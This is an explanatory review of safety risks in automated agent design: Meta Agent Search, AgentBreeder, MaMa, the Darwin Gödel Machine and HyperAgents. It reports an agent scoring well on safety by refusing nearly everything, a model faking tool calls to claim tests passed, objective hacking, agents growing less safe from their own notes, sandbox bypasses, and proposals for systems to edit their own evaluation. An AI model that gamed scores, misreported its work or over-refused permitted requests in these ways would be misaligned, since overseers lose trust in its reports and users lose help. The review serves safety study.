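# Risks of automated agent design: Meta Agent Search and running agent code written by models

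## How Meta Agent Search writes and runs new agents

Meta Agent Search is an algorithm in which one AI model writes the program code of new AI agents. A computer runs each new agent on a set of questions, and the agent's code and score go into a collection that the model reads before writing the next one. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced the algorithm in August 2024 and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The algorithm raises safety questions because it runs the model's new code thousands of times in a single search, and no step waits for a person to read that code.

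A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In this literature, an agent is a program that calls one or more foundation models, often with tools and in several steps, to solve a task. The agent code, which some papers call a scaffold or a harness, consists of the prompts, control flow and tool calls around the model. People have mostly written this code by hand, and a few designs have become standard. Chain-of-thought prompts the model to reason step by step before it answers. In self-refine, the model criticises its own answer and tries again. In debate, several copies of a model with different assigned roles argue towards an answer.

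Hu and colleagues expected hand-written designs to go the way of hand-made image features, which lost out to features that neural networks learn from data. They named the research area automated design of agentic systems, or ADAS, and defined it as the use of a search algorithm to find agents that score well on an evaluation. An ADAS method has three parts:

- The search space is the set of agents that the method can represent at all.
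- The search algorithm decides which candidate to try next. It has to balance small improvements on what already works against attempts at something different.
- The evaluation function gives each candidate a score. Accuracy on a set of questions is the usual choice, though cost, speed or safety could also count.

The search keeps whatever raises the score, so everything it produces depends on the evaluation function. Objective hacking, also called reward hacking, means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Harness tampering is a change to agent code that distorts, intentionally or not, how results are produced, measured, recorded or selected.

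### Why search over code

Earlier methods searched smaller spaces. Promptbreeder changes only the wording of prompts, so it can't produce an agent that takes its steps in a different order. GPTSwarm represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are model calls and other operations, and it searches for the best connections between them. The reviewer at emptysqua.re, a programming blog, explains that a graph search has a fixed set of nodes, while a model that writes Python can use any control flow and add new tool calls.

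Hu and colleagues note that Python is Turing complete, meaning that a Python program can, given enough time and memory, carry out any computation that any computer can. An agent is a computation that includes calls to a model, so every possible agent can be written as a Python program. A search over Python programs could therefore in principle reach any agent, including every agent that a search over prompts or graphs could reach.

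This argument implies that the program exists, but the search may not find it. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, a survey with the same title as the original paper, Madžar and Mekterović (2026) argue that the real search space is the code the model tends to write, which is far smaller than the space of all programs. The designs the search produced fit that view. The reviewer at emptysqua.re found them strikingly similar to the ways people organize work, such as peer review, editorial boards, and committees of experts with assigned roles. These are all common in the text that models learn from.

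The generality matters for safety even if the search uses little of it. Unlike a search over prompts, which produces text, a search over Python can produce code that can do anything Python can do on the machine where it runs, including deleting files and opening network connections.

### One iteration, step by step

The meta agent is an agent that writes or modifies other agents. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 inside the agents it wrote. They supplied a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with functions for querying a model and formatting prompts, so the meta agent has to write only one function, "forward", which takes in a task and returns an answer.

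1. Before the first iteration, the researchers seed the archive, the growing store of earlier agents and their scores, with hand-designed agents such as chain-of-thought and self-refine. People wrote this code. The seeding is optional.
2. The meta agent receives the framework, a description of the task and the whole archive, together with an instruction to propose an "interestingly new" agent. It returns its reasoning, a name for the agent and the complete code of the forward function. Nothing has run yet.
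3. The meta agent goes over its own draft twice. In the first round it judges whether the design differs enough from the archive, looks for mistakes and suggests improvements. In the second it checks the code against a list of common programming errors. Neither prompt raises the question of whether the code is safe to run.
4. The search program runs the new function on the validation questions, which serve to score candidates. This is the first point at which unreviewed code runs.
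5. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message, rewrites the function, and the search program runs the new version. This can happen up to five times, so one iteration can run six versions of an agent. Every rerun is a further point at which unreviewed code runs.
6. The agent goes into the archive with its score. No code runs at this step, but the meta agent will read this code as an example when it designs later agents.

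After the search, the agents run again on test questions that were not used in it. The meta agent stays the same throughout, while some other systems edit themselves. Madžar and Mekterović name the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023, a program that uses a model to improve its own code, as a key precursor. Systems after Meta Agent Search went further towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process used to improve AI, so that gains can lead to further gains.

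Code is untrusted if someone runs it before anyone has established that it is safe, and Hu and colleagues call such code untrusted in the instructions for their software. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, holds that all model-written code is untrusted and should run only in a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a container, that limits what running code can reach. Hu and colleagues report that they used containers and inspected code by hand, but their published pseudocode has no step between the meta agent's self-reflection and running the code.

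### How much code runs in one search

One example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, has to infer the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues ran the search for 25 iterations, using easy puzzles with grids of at most five by five cells, 20 for validation and 60 for the final test. Because GPT-3.5 can give different answers to the same question, they scored each agent on the validation puzzles five times.

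That makes 100 runs per agent, and 25 × 20 × 5 = 2,500 runs in total of functions that GPT-4 had written. This assumes that every agent gets a score. Versions that crash and need repair raise the count, and agents that still fail after their last repair lower it. The final test then ran all the discovered agents five times on each of 60 more questions, for up to 7,500 further runs.

Those numbers cover only the agent code that GPT-4 writes. The agents also produce code, because Hu and colleagues required them to answer each puzzle with a program that transforms the grid. An agent prompts GPT-3.5 for a program and then runs it. The framework provides two tools for this. One runs the program on the example grids and reports which of them it got right, and the other runs it on the test grid and returns the result.

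The best agent from the ARC search, which the meta agent named "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", gives an idea of the volume. On each question it does the following:

- It asks GPT-3.5 for five candidate programs, runs all five on the examples and keeps those that solve at least one.
- It collects comments on each survivor from a "human-like" critic and from three experts, on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
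- It rewrites each survivor three times and runs every rewrite.
- It shows the three best results to GPT-3.5, asks for a final program and runs that on the test grid.

The agent runs 5 + 15 + 1 = 21 generated programs for one question if all five candidates survive, and six if none does. Over the 100 validation runs, this one agent can execute up to 2,100 programs. A person could read 25 forward functions before they run, but not the inner programs, because those don't exist until the agent is working on a question.

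The printed code of this agent also contains a fault. Before each rewrite, the agent joins all the comments, splits them into single words, drops the duplicates and rejoins the rest in arbitrary order. A note in the code describes this as a way to avoid redundancy. GPT-3.5 therefore received a scrambled list of words as its "structured feedback". The reviewer at emptysqua.re had already doubted that the experts contribute much, since ARC scores only whether the output grid is correct, and had asked for a test that removes them one by one. The fault strengthens that doubt. It did no harm, and the agent still ranked first, but it went uncorrected through two rounds of self-reflection and 100 scored runs. A harmful side effect that didn't change the score could have gone uncorrected in the same way.

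### What an accident would depend on

In a hypothetical case, the meta agent could design an agent that saves draft programs in a temporary folder and deletes the folder at the end. If a bug left the variable for the folder's name empty, the command would delete the directory from which the researcher started the search. The agent might still answer its questions correctly, in which case it would get a normal score and a place in the archive. Hu and colleagues report no such incident.

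An agent might also revise its answer until a critic returns the word "True". The framework's self-refine example stops after five attempts, but a generated variant might have no such limit. If the critic kept writing "true" in lower case, the loop would never end, and every pass would cost money. Hu and colleagues estimate that a single ARC run already costs about $500, mostly for GPT-3.5 calls during evaluation.

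How bad either accident gets depends on what the running code can reach:

- File access decides whether the faulty deletion destroys a disposable copy or somebody's work.
- Network access decides whether a mistake stays on the machine.
- Credentials, such as the key that authorises paid model calls, decide what the code can do in the user's name.
- Limits on time and spending decide how long a runaway loop lasts.

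Under the instructions that Hu and colleagues published with their code, the user stores an OpenAI key on the system and starts the search directly in a conda environment. Conda keeps the Python packages of different projects apart but does not restrict access to files or the network, so on an ordinary laptop the generated code would have the user's own permissions. A container with no link to outside folders would confine the faulty deletion. It would do little about the endless loop, because an agent needs the network and a working key to call its model. Stopping the loop requires a cap on time or spending.

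### What the search achieved in 2024

Both models are long out of date, but the benchmark results explain why others took up the method. On ARC, the best agent from the search solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed one. Hu and colleagues also ran separate searches of 30 iterations on reading comprehension, school mathematics in several languages, graduate-level science and a broad multi-task exam. The gains were large in reading and mathematics, but in science and on the multi-task exam they were small enough for the margins of error to overlap. The search also beat a method that optimises only prompts, by 79.4 to 69.1 in reading and 53.4 to 30.6 in mathematics, which is some support for searching over code rather than prompts alone.

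El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, later repeated the search with the same pair of models, averaged the results over three runs, and found them less favorable. They also tried a variant in which the meta agent saw only the seven seed agents, not its own earlier designs.

| Test | Best hand-designed agent, Hu and colleagues | Meta Agent Search, Hu and colleagues | Best seed agent, El and colleagues | Search with full archive, El and colleagues | Search with seed agents only, El and colleagues |
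|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| Multi-task exam | 65.9 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| Science | 31.6 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The gain in reading shrank by about half, and the gain in mathematics nearly vanished. On all four tests the search did slightly or clearly better when it ignored its own discoveries, which casts some doubt on the idea that the archive supplies stepping stones to better designs. Hu and colleagues had seen a hint of this in mathematics, where a search that began with an empty archive reached 67.5 and the seeded one reached 53.4. However, three runs are few for such a noisy procedure, and El and colleagues got good results when they showed the meta agent only the best earlier designs. They also calculated that a search takes about 15,000 questions to pay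 for itself on two of the four tests and never does on the other two.

Newer methods have outperformed Meta Agent Search. *FlowMAS* (2026) compares it with AFlow, another 2024 method that searches over code, on six benchmarks using three foundation models. With each model, Meta Agent Search's average score is 6 to 8 points lower than AFlow's.

The 2024 experiments covered only single-step question answering. None of the tasks called for an agent to use files, accounts or websites, so the scores don't measure how generated agents behave when a task does. Researchers have since applied the method to tasks where an agent takes many steps and each step changes what it faces next. *ADIAS* (2026) covers five benchmarks of this type, including simulated online shopping and household tasks, and its automatically designed agents average 78.4 points, compared with 62.6 for the strongest earlier method.

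## What the authors said about the dangers, and how far their safeguards reach

Hu and colleagues discuss safety in three paragraphs near the end of their paper. They first address the code their search runs, then whether they should have published the method and what it may lead to.

### Malicious code and destructive code

Hu and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that generated code will do anything overtly malicious in their settings and with the models they used. They add that such code could still act destructively because of limits in the models' capability or alignment. A model with limited capability might make a mistake, such as writing a clean-up command that deletes the wrong folder. A poorly aligned model might produce code that serves a goal other than the user's, such as an agent that gets a high score by searching the disk for the stored answers.

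They give no measurement for "highly unlikely", such as a count of harmful passages or a trial with a model trained to do damage. The judgement still seems sound for the experiments they ran, because the tasks were exam questions and puzzles, the prompts asked only for new designs with high scores, and no outsider was writing the questions to steer the code. For the claim about destructive code, they cite two earlier works, one of which is about malware source code in public GitHub repositories. That work is presumably relevant because models learn to program from such repositories, including the malware in them.

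That judgement is weaker when agents handle text from strangers, such as web pages or customer requests. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an analytics tool in which a model turned users' requests into Python. A malicious user could influence the code by hiding instructions in a request. Hu and colleagues name multi-step real-world applications as a next goal for their method, and in some of those, even a well-behaved model might write malicious code.

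Their software repository includes the same judgement in a warning, which ends by stating that users accept the risks. HyperAgents, a 2026 system whose meta agent writes changes to the system's own repository, repeats the warning almost word for word, including the phrases "current settings" and "the models we use". But the settings and most of the models are different. HyperAgents modifies itself, and its experiments used Claude and Gemini models as well as GPT-4o. The judgement may be true of both systems, but each needs a separate argument to support it.

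### What containers, inspection and warnings can do

As safeguards, Hu and colleagues say they ran all generated code in containers, inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour, and put warnings in the repository. They compare this with the practice in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software, and Voyager, an agent that writes code to play Minecraft.

"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" (ADAS) describes the containers as secure and isolated, but doesn't specify which folders and connections the code could use, or how much memory. Every agent has to call GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's servers, so the containers must have had some outside connection. A container doesn't protect against misleading scores, because an agent can produce one without leaving the container. The HyperAgents documentation lists misleading scores as a possible failure, and a 2026 audit checked the records of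 ADAS runs for faults in how they produced their results.

Hu and colleagues do not say whether they inspected the code before or after it ran. Inspecting it beforehand could have prevented damage instead of only revealing it afterwards. Reading the final agents would have been manageable, since one search of 25 iterations and four of 30 produce 145 agents, and even the elaborate winner on ARC, the grid-puzzle benchmark, takes up less than two printed pages. But each agent could be repaired up to five times, so as many as 870 versions could have run, and the archive receives only the repaired agent. Someone who read the archive afterwards would therefore miss the versions that crashed, such as a function that deletes a folder it needs and then crashes because the folder is gone.

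The repository includes a warning but leaves protection to the user. The set-up instructions from Hu and colleagues don't include a container, the main safeguard that should accompany the warning, so a user who follows them exactly won't have one.

HyperAgents does better here. Its standard script always evaluates new agents inside a Docker container, Docker being a widely used container program, and removes the container after each generation. The documentation also recommends that users:

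- run the system on a dedicated machine that holds no sensitive data
- keep passwords and private data out of the repository, because the script copies all of it into the container
- start with five generations or fewer
- read the changes that the meta agent writes in each generation, and stop the run if one looks dangerous.

The advice is to stop and read the agents' code before the next generation begins. The current generation's code may already have run by then, so reading it only limits further damage, and protection from earlier damage depends on the container.

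### Restricting Python and isolating the process

A developer can restrict what generated code can do from within Python or from outside it. Within Python, a checker rejects code that uses certain operations, such as loading a module that can delete files. Code that passes the check runs with the same permissions as the program around it. The checker's author has to foresee every combination of permitted operations that has the same effect as a forbidden one, which is hard in a language as flexible as Python.

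Isolation limits what the whole process can reach, without restricting the programming language. Agent Sandbox, a project for the container-management system Kubernetes, runs generated code in a container with its own files, processes and network connections. A command to delete everything would still run, but it would delete only the contents of the container.

A flaw in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents that act by writing Python, shows how the first approach can fail. Version 1.14.0 checked code before and during execution. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, a July 2025 entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could get past these checks and run arbitrary code on the host machine. Version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw. The case did not involve Meta Agent Search, and it doesn't show how likely an accident in such a search is.

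NVIDIA concludes from a similar case that filtering is a useful extra layer but only isolation can serve as the security boundary. That conclusion assumes an attacker who keeps looking for a way past the filter. The ADAS experiments had no such attacker, and bugs aren't designed to evade detection, so a simple filter might catch a good share of accidents, though it would miss any that nobody had thought to list.

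The HyperAgents documentation calls the container that isolates its code "not a complete security boundary", because code inside the container can still send network requests or fill up its disk space.

How much a container protects depends on what it blocks. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, describes its approach as a hard boundary made of process sandboxes, virtual machines, limits on file access and controls on outgoing connections. It points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never enter it.

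For Meta Agent Search, a small program outside the container could hold the OpenAI key, forward calls to the model and block all other connections. The same program could enforce a spending cap, which would also stop an endless loop of model calls. Hu and colleagues don't report whether they had anything like this.

Anthropic adds that strict limits on what an agent can access let developers supervise it less closely, and that its coding tool can run unattended for this reason. Less supervision is reasonable if the concern is damage to the machine. But a search for agents also needs trustworthy scores, and of the three safeguards that Hu and colleagues list, only reading the code could expose a false score.

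### The case for publishing

Hu and colleagues argue that publishing their work does more good than harm. They want the research community to know that a programmer can build a powerful ADAS algorithm without expensive graphics processors, using only a model's API, the interface through which programs call it. They also expect ADAS to make agents safer, since it produces explicit workflows that people can read, control and audit. They write that the continued development of self-improving AI "appears inevitable", and they hope to inspire work on what they call safe-ADAS.

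Easy access also helps people with bad aims, because the algorithm optimises for whatever the evaluation function rewards. *Mitigating the AI Safety Impact of Multi-Agent Scaffolds via Self-Improvement*, a project that builds on ADAS, sets out to find both designs that strengthen safety and designs that undermine it, so that developers can learn of them before deployment.

How much publication added to the danger depends on how soon others would have found the method anyway. If the algorithm is as easy to program as Hu and colleagues say, a capable person who wanted to misuse it probably wouldn't have had to wait long. This argument is stronger for publishing the idea than for releasing the software. Hu and colleagues could have shown that ADAS is cheap by publishing only their results, without working scripts, prompts and a list of common coding errors for the meta agent to avoid. But detailed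 publication also lets others check the work, and El and colleagues repeated the search and measured smaller gains.

The argument from readable code is right as a comparison, since Python is far easier to follow than the weights of a neural network. Anyone who reads an agent's main function can see which model calls it makes and in what order. It is harder to see what the agent will do, because that depends on the models' replies.

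Someone also has to read the code. The bug that scrambled the feedback in the best ARC agent was visible in the code, yet it lasted through the whole search. El and colleagues warn in their safety note that systems which an automated loop generates and runs unchecked are hard to audit or control before deployment. Their cost figures suggest that reading the code may get harder as the search goes on. The agents the search designed cost more per question than the hand-designed ones, and the most expensive on average came from the variant in which the meta agent sees the full archive, as in the original algorithm. This is probably because these agents make more or longer model calls, which gives an auditor more to follow.

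Hu and colleagues suggest that safe-ADAS borrow from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The nearest equivalent in Meta Agent Search would be another round of self-reflection, in which the meta agent checks whether the new code is safe to run. This would take little extra compute and would probably catch some blunders, but it could not replace the container. The developers of the library that NVIDIA examined added a safety check by a model, and NVIDIA considers that check open to bypass too.

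The definition of ADAS also allows safety to count towards an agent's score, but the 2024 experiments rewarded only performance. Eighteen months later, *MaMa* (2026) still found safety mechanisms "largely absent from automated design pipelines". It proposes a method based on game theory for designing safer systems.

### General intelligence and self-improvement

Hu and colleagues write that ADAS could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They acknowledge a long debate about whether researchers should advance AI capabilities and call it beyond the scope of their paper, but they argue that publication is net beneficial.

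The reasons Hu and colleagues give can't support a judgement of net benefit, because that judgement has to include the largest possible harm, which they have just set aside. They don't argue that an algorithm for answering exam questions brings AGI hardly any closer, although the weaker results of El and colleagues would support that argument. In fact, Hu and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that ADAS may be the fastest path to powerful agents.

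The prospect of faster progress comes from Clune's own earlier work. *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, describes a way to produce general AI by having algorithms learn the components that people now design by hand. The approach has three pillars: learning the architecture of an AI system, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments and data to train on. Hu and colleagues place ADAS under the first two, because the search designs the structure of an agent and the resulting agents work out the rule of each new puzzle from a few examples. Faster progress towards AGI is therefore part of the purpose of this research, so it is odd to leave it out of the weighing.

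They cite earlier debates, including a 2020 conference paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman on open questions in creating safe open-ended AI, subtitled "tensions between control and creativity". An open-ended algorithm keeps producing new things with no fixed end point, and its users hope for surprises. Meta Agent Search borrows from this tradition, and its prompt tells the meta agent to think outside the box. The more a design departs from what people know, the less they can rely on experience to predict how it will fail. The HyperAgents documentation makes the related point that its system pushes models in novel directions over many generations, where assurances about alignment are weakest.

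Some of the future work that Hu and colleagues propose would make agents harder to inspect. They suggest that ADAS could keep improving agents after deployment, using feedback from users and from the tasks, so a check before release would cover only the first version.

They also propose "higher-order ADAS". The meta agent is itself an agent, so a search could improve it too, and then improve the agent running that search. They call this an exciting direction and attach no safety conditions to it. One of the precursors they cite is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. A higher-order search that worked like Meta Agent Search would rely on a test score instead of a proof. If the test rewarded the wrong thing, the error could carry over into the meta agent and affect every agent it wrote afterwards.

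## Experiments that change the goal of the search or let it rewrite itself

The 2024 searches rewarded only correct answers, and their meta agent never changed. Some later researchers added safety, or its opposite, to the score, and others let the meta agent edit its own code.

### Adding safety to the score

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) started from hand-designed agents that Hu and colleagues had used, and again had a single meta agent write new ones in Python. The search produced 10 new agents in each of 20 generations and scored each one on a capability test and a safety test. The meta agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents it wrote ran on GPT-4o mini.

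In each generation, the program groups all agents by the similarity of their names and code. Within each group it keeps the Pareto front, the agents that no other agent beats on one test without doing worse on the other, so a safe but mediocre agent can survive alongside a capable but unsafe one. The program then picks one or two survivors at random. If it picks two, the meta agent combines them; if it picks one, the meta agent changes it according to an instruction from a prepared list, such as adding an agent for ethical oversight.

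The safety test consists of harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A model judges each response using yes/no questions based on Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles for Claude's behaviour.

Rosser and Foerster ran this search three times, with a different capability test each time, and report an average safety gain of 79.4%. The gain is relative to the safest seed agent, which scored 40.8 out of 100, and it averages three quite different results:

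| Capability test | Capability, seed agents | Capability, chosen agent | Safety, chosen agent | Helpfulness, chosen agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 61.4–78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Multi-task exam | 77.6–81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Science | 28.4–32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Helpfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions that people often get wrong. The seed agents scored between 85.2 and 87.2 on it. Safety more than doubled in the first two runs and rose by about a fifth in the third. The reading agent scored lower on capability than six of the seven seeds, although Rosser and Foerster write that capability held steady or improved. The exam agent lost about 10 points of helpfulness. Only the science agent kept both its capability and its helpfulness, but its safety gain was just 8 points, and the margins of error overlap.

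The science run also produced an agent that scored 95.2 on safety, largely by refusing to answer. Its helpfulness fell to 49.6, but its science score stayed at 31.2, in line with the seeds, so neither of the two tests in the search exposed the problem. Rosser and Foerster ranked agents by the sum of capability and safety, which gives this agent 126.4, compared with 86.0 for the one they chose. They could rule it out because they had also measured helpfulness, which the search did not reward.

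This is objective hacking, and the prepared list may have encouraged it. One of its safety instructions is for the meta agent to add a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects harmful content. An oversensitive fail-safe would produce this behavior, but that explanation is a guess.

### Rewarding unsafe answers, or ignoring safety

Rosser and Foerster also inverted the safety score, so that unsafe answers earned points. They didn't tell the meta agent to look for unsafe designs, because they wanted to model a developer who sets a bad reward by mistake. After 10 generations, the most harmful agent gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the requests. Its reading score of 67.7 was within the seeds' range, so a capability test alone would not have revealed the problem.

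The paper concludes that unsafe agents are easier to find than safe ones, but its results support this only weakly. Plain chain-of-thought prompting already gave unsafe answers to 76.8% of the requests, and the margins of error overlap. The most capable agent from the same run gave unsafe answers to 26.0%, fewer than any seed.

Rosser and Foerster's capability-only mode is closest to the original Meta Agent Search. Its best agents scored 39.4, 58.0 and 43.8 on safety, while the three seed agents in that comparison scored between 17.8 and 55.6. They also tested agents that Hu and colleagues' search had discovered, which scored higher, at 57.0, 76.4 and 61.0. Searching for capability alone did not make agents less safe here. But there are no helpfulness scores for this comparison, so some of the safety may come from useless answers, such as replying to a harmful request with a single letter,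 as in a multiple-choice exam.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying result in *Your Agent May Misevolve*: agents that change through experience can become less safe through retraining the model, storing memories, building tools or optimising the workflow. They tested workflow optimisation with AFlow, the code-searching method that outscored Meta Agent Search in later comparisons.

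Their experiment on memory shows how large such a decline can be. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, practised for three rounds on SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software repairs, and wrote down the strategies it learned. Before practising, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its own notes in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent presumably tried to comply and failed. The model's weights didn't change, and the practice tasks were ordinary repairs. Meta Agent Search works somewhat differently, but it also feeds a record of past work back to a model.

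Differences in how safe the agents were at the start may explain why Shao and colleagues saw a decline and Rosser and Foerster did not. Rosser and Foerster's GPT-4o mini agents failed much of the safety test from the beginning, so their scores had little room to fall, whereas Shao and colleagues' Qwen agent initially refused almost everything. If so, a search that rewards only performance is riskiest with a model that starts out safe.

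Shao and colleagues also found that agents built on leading models of the time, without being asked to do anything harmful, created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases.

### Designing against an attacker

*MaMa*, the method based on game theory, adds an attacker to the search. The meta agent proposes a system of several cooperating agents, and a second model, the meta-adversary, tries 25 attacks on it. Each attack overwrites one agent's instructions to turn it against the rest. The meta agent then revises the design in response to the five most damaging attacks. A design's score gives equal weight to the quality of its normal work and its safety under attack.

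The starting designs already had two common safeguards, which restrict the tools that agents can use. Even so, in one attack a coding system wrote and ran a program that deleted all the files on the user's device. In four test environments, the starting designs averaged between 1.5 and 3.2 for safety under attack on a scale from one to five, and the final designs averaged between 3.8 and 4.6. In many of the final designs, one agent orders an action, another drafts it and a third has to approve it.

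The experiment also included a version of the search that rewarded only quality. In all six environments, its designs were less safe than the full method's and at most slightly better at their normal work. This is better evidence than the AgentBreeder results that the search's goal matters, because the two versions differ mainly in whether the search includes an attacker.

MaMa also avoids the problem of agents that score well on safety by refusing requests, because it measures quality and safety on the same kinds of task. A system that refused everything would get a poor quality score. AgentBreeder measured capability on exam questions and safety on unrelated requests, so an agent could score well on both by answering the exam questions and refusing the other requests.

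When the search was set up to protect against three compromised agents instead of one, the quality of the personal assistant fell from 3.4 to 1.5. MaMa also describes a design as a list of agents, tools and connections instead of free Python, because it is hard to define which parts of arbitrary code an attacker controls. The results therefore don't show that a search over all of Python can be made equally safe.

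The same kind of search can also help an attacker. *AgenticRed* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to optimise systems of agents for automated attacks on AI models.

### Letting the search rewrite itself

Three systems from overlapping groups of researchers differ in how much of the search can change. All three keep the underlying models' weights frozen and improve only the code around the models.

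- **Meta Agent Search** has a fixed meta agent that writes other agents.
- **The Darwin Gödel Machine** is a coding agent that edits its own code, so a better version also does the next round of editing. People wrote the step that turns test results into an instruction about what to change, and the system can't edit that step.
- **HyperAgents** puts the meta agent and the agent that solves the tasks into one editable program. The meta agent can therefore change how it decides what to change.

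*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three from ADAS, starts with a simple agent that can run shell commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent receives a proposed change based on its own test logs and edits its own code to make that change, producing a new agent. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

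After 80 iterations, the agent solved 50% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The improvements were sensible engineering, such as replacing a single passage instead of rewriting a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. The final agent performed comparably to the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best closed ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that copied ADAS's approach, in which the starting agent did all the editing. It improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This supports the idea that better coding agents make better edits to themselves, at least when the task is coding.

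The instruction step shows a model the benchmark's hidden tests for a failed task, which could leak answers into the design. The prompt asks only for general improvements, but the stronger evidence against this concern comes from Polyglot, a separate coding benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot's tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, and leaked answers wouldn't explain that gain.

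### Whether the ability to improve carries over

Outside coding, an agent may get better at its task without getting better at editing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a system can learn to improve agents in general. They first let hyperagents develop on two tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

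Their measure, imp@50, is the gain in test score after 50 iterations. The researchers freeze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations, select the best on validation questions and subtract the starting agent's test score from the winner's. A score of 1 would mean that every grade matched the human experts' grades. They also transferred the two parts of a hyperagent separately, to see which one mattered. The figures are medians of five runs:

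| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hyperagent | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0–0.010 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so it had learned ways of improving agents that were useful beyond its original tasks. Among other things, the hyperagents had added a record of past scores and notes on what had worked. One had also learned to check for lopsided predictions. This check showed that its paper reviewer, which was right only 49% of the time, was accepting 99% of submissions. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

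But 0.630 overstates how much better the grading became. The original task agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so its score is little evidence of how well the underlying model can grade. Some of the gain therefore comes from fixing the format. The transferred meta agents showed a more modest but still useful skill. They could diagnose and fix a failing agent in an unfamiliar task, which the original meta agent mostly failed to do in 50 iterations.

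### How close this comes to runaway improvement

In runaway improvement, each round of self-modification would make the next one more productive, for many rounds. One test would be to measure imp@50 for meta agents from successive rounds and see whether it keeps rising. The transfer experiment shows one large increase from almost nothing, which can't establish a trend.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether self-improvement compounds when they let the hyperagents edit themselves for 200 iterations on the grading task. Agents with earlier experience started ahead and reached 0.640, while those without it almost caught up, reaching 0.610. The final difference was not statistically significant. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred iterations. In the HyperAgents paper, they write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

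The system also couldn't alter the evaluation, the tasks, the underlying model or, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents. In a side experiment, the researchers let it rewrite that rule, starting from random selection. Its average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the human-written rule. These differences weren't significant either, but they provide no evidence that the system can write a better selection rule than its designers did.

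An archive of old agents seems to help when the search uses them as starting points, but not when a model has to read them all. The two self-modifying systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, did worse without an archive. They use it mainly as a stock of parents, so they can return to a good version after a bad edit. Meta Agent Search gives the meta agent the whole archive to read, including the failures. In tests by El and colleagues, it did better without its earlier discoveries. It also averaged 55.2 when the meta agent saw only the seven best designs so far, compared with 52.2 when it saw the whole archive.

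Frozen models limit these experiments, but the models available to such systems are getting better at research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that safeguards such as sandboxing may become less effective as the systems grow more capable. The experiments so far have not reached that speed. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, or roughly six a day, which is few enough for a person to read the code changes. Cheaper and faster models would leave less time to read each change.

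HyperAgents credits its fixed evaluation with making the experiments safer, but also proposes letting later versions of the system modify that evaluation and eventually even the hardware. A system that can edit its own evaluation could raise its score by making the test easier.

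## What audits found in the runs of agent-writing systems

An agent can also raise its score by changing the records that the evaluation reads, without editing the evaluation itself. Zhang and colleagues describe such an agent in an appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper.

The researchers had noticed that when its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. It could report that every test had passed when no test had run. The researchers gave their self-editing system the goal of stopping this. To detect it, they used markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever a tool ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

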